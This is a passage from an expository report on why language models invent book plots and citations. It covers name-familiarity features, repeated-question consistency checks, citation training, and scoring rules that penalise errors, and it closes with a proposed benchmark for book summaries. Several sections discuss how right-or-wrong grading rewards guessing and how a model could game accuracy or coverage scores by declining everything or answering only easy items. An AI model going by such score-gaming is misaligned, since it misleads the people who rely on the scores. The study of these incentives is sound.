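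Several of the "known answer" features that respond to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They were apparently still strong enough to suppress the "can't answer" features. Turning down the "known answer" features far enough made the model decline to answer. These features therefore seem to respond to a familiar name even when the model does not know the fact the user wants.

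Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a misfire and says it can happen when Claude "recognizes a name but doesn't know anything else about that person". That understates the information the model had about Karpathy. It had linked him with the right field, which made its wrong answer plausible.

The same thing could happen with a familiar author and an unfamiliar book. This is an inference, because the study did not include requests for book summaries. Suppose a user asks for a summary of *Tidewater Dreams*, the invented Isabel Allende novel from the summer reading list. Allende's name would activate the "known answer" features, which would suppress the default refusal, and the model would then build a plot from what it associates with Allende. If the user gave the same title with an unknown author, the model would be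 more likely to refuse.

If the inference is correct, the riskiest requests are about minor or nonexistent books by famous authors and small details of famous books, such as the page on which Darcy first proposes, rather than about the most obscure books. The reading list fits this prediction but does not test it, because the prompt that produced it is unknown. A direct test would attribute invented titles to both famous and unknown authors and count how often the model refuses in each case.

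Newer models still mistake one name for another. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know about 5% of a set of invented names, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14% to 20%. But when a name was a near miss for a real public figure's, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took it for that person's 66% of the time. Reading a near miss as the real name helps if the user made a typo, but it is riskier with books, because two books can have titles that differ by only a word.

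### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in two small Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They tested the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, but not books. Film and song titles are the closest to book titles in this research.

The researchers first asked each model for facts about every name, such as the director of a film. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature:

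separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature that responded to 90% of the known names and 5% of the unknown ones would score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Reversing the subtraction identified features that responded mainly to unknown names. The best features worked for all four types of name. One responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

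Adding one of these features to the model's internal activity by hand, which is called steering, changed its answers. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the chat version of the smaller model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James. Turning up the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common. The model had declined to say when Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, was born, but after steering it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The larger Gemma model reacted less strongly to steering.

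The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by suppressing recall. Later parts of the model normally attend to the name in the question and retrieve facts connected with it, but they attend to it less when the feature is active. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma without chat training, yet the same features control refusals in the chat version. Pretraining apparently produced a signal of familiarity that chat training then used.

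Asking the model directly was less informative. When asked "Are you sure you know the movie...?" or the equivalent question for the other types, the smaller model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

They also looked for features that predict wrong answers when a chat model does answer. The best one, in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma, had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that the signal is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.73 is useful but leaves many errors undetected. In ordinary text, the feature responds to passages about missing information, such as a news report that a patient's condition "was not disclosed".

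The names that the researchers discarded are most like Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, because a model that can accurately describe the book's premise but not its chapters would get some facts right and others wrong. The clear separation between known and unknown names therefore shows little about how the features behave for a partly known book.

### Familiar subjects and false claims

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names of each type. The models' internal activity separated famous names, such as the poet Adam Mickiewicz, from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for every type in every model, even the smallest.

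Brzezinka measured accuracy only for the athletes, and it depended far more on model size. Under a lenient standard, the smallest model described 6 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 33. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Among the famous athletes, no internal signal reliably separated correct answers from false ones.

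The models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked only who the person was, in one sentence, and did not mention that the models could decline. Even so, a model can evidently have a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still write a confident biography.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why errors about familiar subjects are so hard to detect. A model may correctly answer that Barack Obama studied in Chicago because the two names often appear together, but the same association can lead it to answer wrongly that he was born there. The researchers gave two small models 12,293 factual questions and then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. A large change in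 a wrong answer's probabilities meant that the answer had depended on associations with the subject, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, while a small change meant that the model had mostly been guessing without using the name.

Detectors that read the internal activity of Llama 3 8B identified the guesses well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that came from associations. Training the model to decline also worked much less well on those errors. The internal activity behind these errors looks like genuine recall because the model is recalling something real about the subject, but using it to answer the wrong question.

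| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Wrong, from association | Wrong, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Nearly all the errors about the least popular subjects were guesses, which a detector can usually catch. For the most popular subjects, about three errors in ten came from associations. The model is right more often about famous subjects, but a larger share of its mistakes about them are hard to detect. This is the best support so far for the inference about Allende, whose name would bring up many true associations that do not belong to *Tidewater Dreams*. However, each question covered a single fact, and a plot summary contains dozens.

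Some evidence suggests that a model can tell where its knowledge of a subject ends. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers trained models on diary entries and then asked them to recall everything one person had written and nothing else. Every type of model tested could do this once it was large enough. An assistant that could do the same with books would recount the part of a plot it knew and then stop. But these models learned from complete diary entries, whereas a model usually learns about a little-known book from scattered reviews and mentions.

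### Asking the same question several times

Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't see the model's features, but they can ask a question more than once. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed an idea from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because two witnesses making up a story can easily both say "yes" but will seldom invent the same details.

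The researchers had each of six models suggest 1,000 titles of books and articles on computer science. They counted a title as real if a web search found it in exactly those words. Even GPT-4, the best of the six, had invented 47% of its titles. They then tested two kinds of question, without giving the models access to a search engine. The direct question was whether the title existed, and they put it ten times in each of three wordings. The indirect question was who wrote it, which they asked in three separate sessions. The model itself then estimated how far each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the score was the average:

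agreement = (overlap of 1 and 2 + overlap of 1 and 3 + overlap of 2 and 3) / 3

If two sessions name the same authors and the third names entirely different ones, the overlaps are 100%, 0% and 0%, which average to 33% agreement. A low score suggests an invented title. For example, a model answered "yes" when asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but credited it to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, without the words "A Survey".

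Asking GPT-4 for a title's authors separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question about whether the title existed did about as well. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better. Combining the two questions worked best for every model, but neither question helped much with the smallest models. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with models catching more of their own false statements where they had more knowledge. Self-checking is therefore least reliable for the books an assistant knows least about, where it is needed most.

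The check can also flag a genuine reference as fabricated, because a model may remember a real title but not its authors and then give answers that disagree. A user who discards every flagged reference will lose some genuine ones.

### Checking a chapter summary

Agrawal and colleagues suggested extending their method beyond references by asking for distinctive details. For a chapter summary, the assistant would write a draft, turn each specific claim into an open question that does not contain the answer, and ask each question in several new sessions that do not include the draft. The sessions have to be separate because a model tends to build on its first answer when that answer is in the same session.

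Suppose an assistant has drafted a summary of chapter 7 of *Pride and Prejudice* and asks each question five times. Five answers make ten pairs, and agreement is the share of those pairs that match in meaning. The answers here are made up to show the method.

| Claim in the draft | Question | Five answers | Agreement | In the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane falls ill at Netherfield | Who falls ill, and where? | Jane, at Netherfield (5) | 10/10 | True |
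| Jane rode there on horseback | How does Jane get to Netherfield? | On horseback (4), by carriage (1) | 6/10 | True |
| The apothecary is Mr. Perry | What is the apothecary's name? | Perry (2), Jones, Harding, Wells | 1/10 | False: he is Mr. Jones |
| Elizabeth meets Darcy in the grounds when she arrives | Where does Elizabeth first see Darcy when she arrives? | In the grounds (5) | 10/10 | False: in the breakfast parlor |

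The assistant could state Jane's illness as fact and hedge the detail about the horse. It should leave out the apothecary's name but could still say that an apothecary visits, if the answers agree on that. Perry is the apothecary in *Emma*, so the check would have caught a misattribution. Asking about each claim also works better than comparing five complete summaries, since a summary may omit a true event to save space.

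The claim about Darcy gets a perfect score but is false. In the BBC's 1995 serial, Elizabeth does meet Darcy outdoors as she arrives. A model that learned the scene from descriptions of the serial would give the same wrong answer every time.

Agreement also means little if the answer is easy to guess. A model asked five times what happens in chapter 7 of Johnson's book might reply each time that Johnson struggles with government bureaucracy, which it could guess from the subtitle. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognize names, credits a model with recognizing a name only if it states a specific true fact that is hard to guess and does not follow from the prompt. A consistency check for books could likewise ignore claims that follow from the title or the genre.

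A draft with twenty claims would need a hundred extra answers, plus the comparisons. Agrawal and colleagues called their method "impractically expensive", though it needed far fewer questions for each title. An assistant could save money by checking only names, numbers, quotations and chapter locations, which a model is most likely to get wrong.

### When every answer contains the same error

A consistency check measures whether a model repeats an answer, and a model can give the same false answer every time. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The familiar part of the title led GPT-4 to the same wrong answer each time, much as Karpathy's name led to a plausible paper.

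Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using trivia and science questions. They counted an error as consistent if the model's preferred answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. So asking the same question repeatedly misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

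One check groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. It had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance, on errors the model repeated consistently. Detectors trained on the model's internal activity did better on the consistent errors, but they were also less accurate on these than on the varying ones.

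Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again. When one Qwen model made a consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer and trained a detector on the internal activity of both. This improved detection for all four models they tested. A user could more simply ask assistants from two companies the same open question. Two models can still share a mistake that is common online, and the BBC's version of Elizabeth's arrival could easily be one.

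### Where the model learned a claim

If an assistant could name the study guide or review where it learned a claim, the user could check it. Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for remembering which document a token came from. Plot facts also rarely come from a single source. A model may have seen Jane's illness in the novel, in several study guides and in hundreds of student essays. Chapter 7 of *Pride and Prejudice* would be a good place to check the claim about her illness even if the model had never seen that chapter. According to *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026), how models should credit the data behind their answers is an open problem.

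In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train the ability directly. They continued pretraining small Qwen models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, using each document's title as its label. The simple method put the title at the end of the text. The more active method also trained the models on questions that named a document and asked for facts from it, and on questions that drew on several documents, with answers that named the source of each fact. These exercises came to about seven times as much text as the original documents.

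The table gives the share of citations that were correct. For the scientific papers and new documents, a citation was correct if the model named the document on which the question was based. For the Wikipedia questions, the cited article only had to support the claim.

| Model and method | Wikipedia | Scientific papers | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, title at the end | 24.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
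| Qwen 2.5 7B, with exercises | 30.9% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1, with three examples | 23.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers but named none of the papers correctly. The comparison with the Qwen models is not quite fair, because GPT-4.1 had to write titles freely while they could choose only from a list of real ones. GPT-4.1 did better on Wikipedia, probably in part because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, so a model can guess it. A model could likewise guess that a claim about Elizabeth Bennet belongs with *Pride and Prejudice*, but that would not show whether the claim came from the novel or a film.

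The exercises taught the model to do more than guess. In a separate test on the new documents, it cited correctly 40% of the time when the title offered few clues. But three in four of its citations were wrong on the main test of new documents, so a user could not rely on them.

Tools outside the model can search the training data instead. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for OLMo, whose training data are public. It highlights each stretch of an answer that appears word for word in the data and links it to the source documents, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. This suits quotations better than summaries, since a summary in fresh wording may have no long matches. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. In a test on computer code, described in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*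 (2026), renaming the variables stopped the tool from matching longer passages. The public cannot search the training data of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini this way.

Even when the user supplies the text, some claims may still come from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing facts, mostly dates, in passages they gave six small models. The same test on a novel might change Elizabeth's walk from three miles to five. A summary that still says three has drawn on memory. In the study, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory, depending on the model, and larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more than smaller ones. The rates also depended on the size of the change. For one Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

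The four larger models cited a supplied passage in 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as in answers that came from the passages. So a citation to the user's own text doesn't prove that the model used that text, and the only way to tell whether the passage supports the claim is to compare the two.

An assistant could also say whether a claim came from the supplied text or from memory. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, then asked whether each answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. Swapping the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. The researchers also tried replacing the internal record that the model had built up while reading the question and answering. When they swapped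 in the record from a run with a different document, the reply always followed the new record. The models were therefore not just rereading the document to see whether it fitted the answer.

The researchers kept only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and source, so these results do not measure how accurate such reports are. They also could not tell whether the internal record shows that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. When a user pastes in a well-known novel, the text and the model's memory will usually agree, so "from your text" may mean only that the text contains the claim.

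## Scoring a summary so that admitted ignorance counts

The surest way to check a summary's accuracy is to have someone who has read the book verify each claim. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this for 26 recent books of fiction. Other researchers had split short biographies and summaries of short stories into claims, but this was the first large study to do so with summaries of whole books.

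### Claims checked by people who had read the book

Reading a novel takes days, so the researchers hired 14 people through the freelance site Upwork and bought electronic copies of books from 2023 and 2024 that these readers had already read for pleasure. They chose recent books because famous older ones, though easier to find readers for, might have been in the models' training data.

Five models then summarized every book from the text. The program cut each book into pieces, and the model summarized each piece and merged the results into one summary. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, each worded to make sense on its own. A reader labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where possible. The readers also commented on each summary as a whole. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and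 paid $200.

| Model | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 11% | 65% |

Most of the remaining claims were partly supported. Every claim was faithful in only five of the 130 summaries. The ranking reflects more than model quality, because Claude 3 Opus got pieces of up to 180,000 tokens, enough for most of the books, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral got about 2,000 tokens at a time. All five models are now old.

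The types of error matter more for later tests. About 39% of the unfaithful claims that the researchers classified misstated the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misstated an event. In one summary, a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. This never happens in the book, but no single sentence in a novel would say that two characters never had a conversation. Readers had to reason from the story to reject half of the errors, including ones like this, so the kind of text search that catches false quotations would not have helped.

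Models were poor substitutes for the readers. With a whole book in its prompt, Claude 3 Opus reached an F1 score of 96 out of 100 at recognizing faithful claims but only 58 at recognizing unfaithful ones. It caught none of the few unfaithful claims in its own summaries.

Since then, checking by models has become part of commercial testing. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, describes such a check for legal work. One model lists statements that the source documents contradict or do not support, and a second model reviews the list and removes any that were wrongly flagged. The same two steps could work for novels, though legal files probably state more of their facts outright. Hicke and colleagues' method of matching summary sentences to chapters is another cheap substitute for human readers, but a sentence can match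 a chapter and still describe it inaccurately.

The models Kim and colleagues tested had the text of each book, so they had little reason to write "I don't know". When a model summarizes from memory, admitting ignorance is often the best thing it can write, but doing so doesn't raise the percentage of faithful claims. That percentage also doesn't fall when a model leaves things out. Claude 3 Opus was the most faithful of the five models, yet readers criticized half of its summaries for omitting something important.

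### Why most tests reward guessing

Suppose a test asks what happens in chapter 7 of Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, and gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and none by admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

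Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with two models that have the same knowledge. Model A signals when it is unsure and never makes anything up, while Model B guesses. Model B scores higher, so a developer who picks models by score will pick the one that invents answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

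Multiple-choice tests are the worst case, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), because a random guess has a real chance of earning the point. A zero on such a test also doesn't show whether the model sensibly declined to answer or failed.

This argument describes an incentive but doesn't measure how strongly models have responded to it. Right-or-wrong grading is also useful because it shows how much a model can recall when it has to answer, whereas a cautious model might otherwise decline questions it could get right. But someone who wants to rely on a summary needs to know how often the model is wrong, and a count of right answers doesn't show that.

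Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding more tests for hallucination will not be enough while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. They want the existing tests to be scored differently.

### When a claim is worth making

The simplest change is to subtract points for errors. Let a true claim earn c points, a false claim lose w points, and silence earn 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the claim earns on average

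p · c − (1 − p) · w

The model should make the claim only if this is more than 0. Multiplying out gives p · c + p · w > w, and so

p > w / (c + w)

With c = 2 and w = 3, the break-even point is 3/5, or 60%. Suppose an assistant is summarizing chapter 7 of *Pride and Prejudice*. It is 95% sure that Jane falls ill, 70% sure that she rode to Netherfield on horseback, and 20% sure that the apothecary is called Mr. Perry. Stating these claims would earn 1.75, 0.5 and −2 points on average, respectively, so the assistant should state the first two and leave out the name.

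Only the ratio of w to c matters, so doubling both changes nothing. Ordinary grading is the special case in which errors are free.

| Points for a true claim | Points lost for a false claim | Speak if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues start with a confidence target t and derive the penalty from it. They set the reward at 1 and the penalty at t/(1 − t), and state the reward and penalty in the question's instructions. (For a target of 75% they give the penalty as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) Some school exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

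Stating the confidence target in the instructions matters because no single penalty for wrong answers suits every purpose. Without a stated target, a model that answers only when it is 90% sure will score lower than one that guesses more if the penalty is light, and higher if it is heavy. Neither result shows which model better estimates what it knows. If the instructions state the target, the same model can aim for the best score at every setting. A tester can then ask the same questions with several targets and check whether the model answers fewer of them, and gets fewer wrong, as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state any percentages.

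For a book summary, the penalty could depend on the level of detail. Getting a means of transport wrong in chapter 7 does little harm, but a false quotation may end up in print, as Rosenbaum's did. A test could set w at 3 for plot details and 18 for quotations, with c = 2 for both. A model should then quote only if it is more than 90% sure of the words.

Graders should score each claim separately rather than the summary as a whole. If a summary makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A test that fails any summary with an error would reward a model for writing two sentences. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark has a similar rule, where a single serious fabrication reduces a task's score to zero. That makes sense for a document a lawyer may file in court, but it would encourage models to write book summaries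 that contain almost no information. Kalai and colleagues' basic framework also treats an answer with any falsehood as an error, though they suggest that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers.

When testers score a summary claim by claim, a model could gain points by adding true but trivial claims, such as that Jane has sisters. They can prevent this by deciding in advance which facts count.

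### A benchmark that subtracts for errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a penalty for errors into a test of factual knowledge. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Each model had to answer from memory, under an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model then sorted the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The two main results are

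index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so answering raises the score on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The hallucination rate is measured only over the questions the model did not get right, not over all its answers. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer.

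Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives October 2026 results for a revised version with 3,000 questions. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Two figures in each row of the table come from Artificial Analysis, and the other two are approximate values calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index |
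|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index of the 36 models in the first test, and only two others scored above 0. GPT-5 got more than twice as many answers right as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but its index was lower because it was wrong so much more often.

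The two newer models got their high scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than any other model in the revised test. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers but left most of the remaining questions unanswered. Artificial Analysis (2026) noticed the same pattern in June, when Claude Fable 5 set a record on the first version through accuracy rather than a low number of hallucinations. Which of the two current models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Based on the figures in the table, Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher if the penalty were larger.

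Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. This is a small step toward what Kalai and colleagues asked for. The ranking's other test of general knowledge, HLE-Diamond, still rewards only correct answers.

The index is weak evidence of how well a model would summarize a book. Jackson and colleagues wanted to test knowledge of a subject rather than of particular texts, so their system rewrote or dropped questions that depended on one source. Except in fields such as law, where the exact text matters, it avoided questions about publication details and page numbers. The system was supposed to avoid questions like what happens in chapter 7 of a book.

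*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints a question about the philosopher Paul Redding's work, but even that asks only for the year he introduced a certain phrase. A model might get the year right without being able to explain Redding's argument, or the reverse. Every question in the test also has a correct answer, so none is about something that doesn't exist, like the made-up novels in the summer reading list.

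Another problem is that partly correct answers earn no credit. If the right figure is 24.8 and the model answers "25", it gets 0 points, the same as if it hadn't answered. That may be fair for engineering data, but an assistant summarizing a book should often fall back on a more general claim. Someone who asks about chapter 7 of Johnson's book is better off with a correct account of the premise than with nothing, so a test for books should score that account higher than no answer.

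The instructions also leave out the size of the penalty. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will score lower than one that answers when it is 51% sure, although both have followed the advice to admit ignorance.

### Scoring stated confidence

The break-even rule decides whether to make a claim, but it treats a claim with a 61% chance of being true like one with a 99% chance. If an assistant attaches a percentage to each claim, the test can score the percentages too. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For n claims,

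Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the stated confidence in claim i, between 0 and 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and answering "50%" every time gives 0.25.

The confidences in this summary of chapter 7 are invented. The last column shows the penalties for a model that makes the same claims with 90% confidence in each.

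| Claim | Confidence | True? | Penalty | Penalty at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane falls ill at Netherfield | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Elizabeth walks there to see her | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Elizabeth first meets Darcy in the grounds | 0.9 | No | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Jane rode there on horseback | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The apothecary is Mr. Perry | 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.266 | 0.33 |

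Doubting the last two claims worsened the score on the horse but improved it by more on the apothecary. Because the score squares each error, a false claim stated with 90% confidence gets 81 times the penalty of a true claim stated with the same confidence.

A model can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. If a claim has a chance p of being true and the model states q, the average penalty is

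p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p · (1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first disappears when q = p, so the honest number is the best one.

Five claims are far too few for a reliable score, though. A model that put 50% on everything would have scored 0.25 here and beaten the more informative summary, because of one confident error about Darcy. To see why, it helps to group the claims by stated confidence and split the score into three parts:

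Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + difficulty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the confidence of each group and the share of its claims that are true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share for the whole summary, so it rises if the model puts true and false claims into different groups. Difficulty is s · (1 − s), where s is the overall share of true claims. In the example, two of the three claims at 90% are true, one of the two at 50% is true, and s is 0.6. The score is therefore 0.033 − 0.007 + 0.24 = 0.266. The model that gives every claim 50% scores 0.01 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.25. That model is a little better calibrated, but a user can't tell which claims to trust because they all have the same confidence.

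The Brier score also doesn't measure what the summary leaves out. An assistant that said only that Jane Austen wrote the novel would score close to 0.

### A proposed test for book summaries

This proposed test combines readers' knowledge of the books, as in Kim and colleagues' study, with a penalty for errors and a score for stated confidence. The model would summarize 200 books, in four groups of 50, without a search tool.

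| Group | Example | A good answer to a question about chapter 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | *Pride and Prejudice* | What happens in the chapter |
| Lesser-known | *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* | The premise, and an admission that the model doesn't know the chapter |
| Recent | A novel that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff | "I don't know this book" |
| Nonexistent | An invented title | "I don't know this book" |

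The last two groups need the same answer because a model without a search tool cannot tell them apart. If the test had only invented titles, a model could do well by calling every unfamiliar book a fake. Including recent books would expose that habit, because those books are real. The tester would have to replace the recent books for each new generation of models. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests on when models should decline, similarly treats a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest knowledge cutoff.

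The invented titles should be as plausible as those in the summer reading list, and the tester should check library catalogs to confirm that nobody has used them. The tester should attribute half to famous authors and half to made-up ones, to test whether a famous name makes a model more likely to invent a plot. *Tidewater Dreams* would no longer work, because models may have learned from the news coverage that it is not real.

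For each title, the model would get one question at each level of detail, in a separate conversation so that one answer cannot give away another:

- existence: when the book came out, and from which publisher
- premise: what situation the book starts from
- plot or main argument: how the conflict ends, or what the author concludes
- chapter contents: what happens in a given chapter
- exact wording: the sentence in which a certain thing happens
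- page number: where that sentence stands in a given edition

The model could answer with a confidence percentage, give a more general answer, or decline. The instructions would state that a true answer earns 2 points, a false one loses 3, and declining earns 0. A correct but more general answer would earn 1 point, so a model that can recall only a book's premise would score higher by giving the premise than by declining.

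People who have read the books would write the questions and the answer key. At Kim and colleagues' rate of $200 a book, this would cost $30,000 for the 150 real titles. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because writing six questions is quicker than checking five summaries. The key should allow for several correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer that doesn't match the key may still be valid. The readers should also drop questions that depend on taste, since taste was the reason for rejecting about 7% of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues classified.

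*AbstentionBench* counts an answer as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. That definition is too generous for book summaries, because a full, invented account of chapter 7 would qualify if it came with a warning that AI can make mistakes. In this test, a warning about the answer as a whole would not affect the score, and any specific claim that follows it would still count as a claim.

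If T is the number of true answers, F the number of false ones, and K the number of questions about famous and lesser-known books, the first two scores are

accuracy = T / (T + F)

coverage = T / K

T in the second formula includes only answers about those K questions. (Artificial Analysis uses "accuracy" for something closer to this second score.) The third score, the calibration gap, is calculated by grouping the answers by stated confidence and averaging the distance between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are true.

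A model could do well on any one of these scores without being useful. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, 80 about famous and lesser-known books and 20 about recent and nonexistent ones. It knows 40 of the first 80 answers well enough to be right 95% of the time. If it guesses on the other 40, it is right 10% of the time, and its guesses on the last 20 are all wrong.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Coverage | Calibration gap | Points |
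|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the 40 it knows, at 90% confidence | 95% | 48% | 5 | 70 |
| Answer only the 5 easiest, at 100% | 100% | 6% | 0 | 10 |
| Answer everything, at 95% | 42% | 53% | 53 | −90 |
| Answer everything, at 42% | 42% | 53% | 0 | −90 |

The first strategy is clearly the best for a user, but it doesn't score highest on accuracy, coverage or calibration. Answering only the easiest questions gives perfect accuracy, and guessing at everything gives the highest coverage. The last strategy is perfectly calibrated because it states the model's average success rate as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score would rate the last strategy worse than the first, at 0.24 against 0.05, but it would give a perfect 0 to the model that gave only five easy answers.

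In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know much, so it presumably got this rate by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer.

These points are harder to game, but a model can still rank well by never answering. It would get 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each group of titles and each level of detail. The breakdown would show that a model that refuses everything handles nonexistent books perfectly but is useless for *Pride and Prejudice*. With 50 titles in a group, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the results could reveal large weaknesses but couldn't rank models with similar scores.

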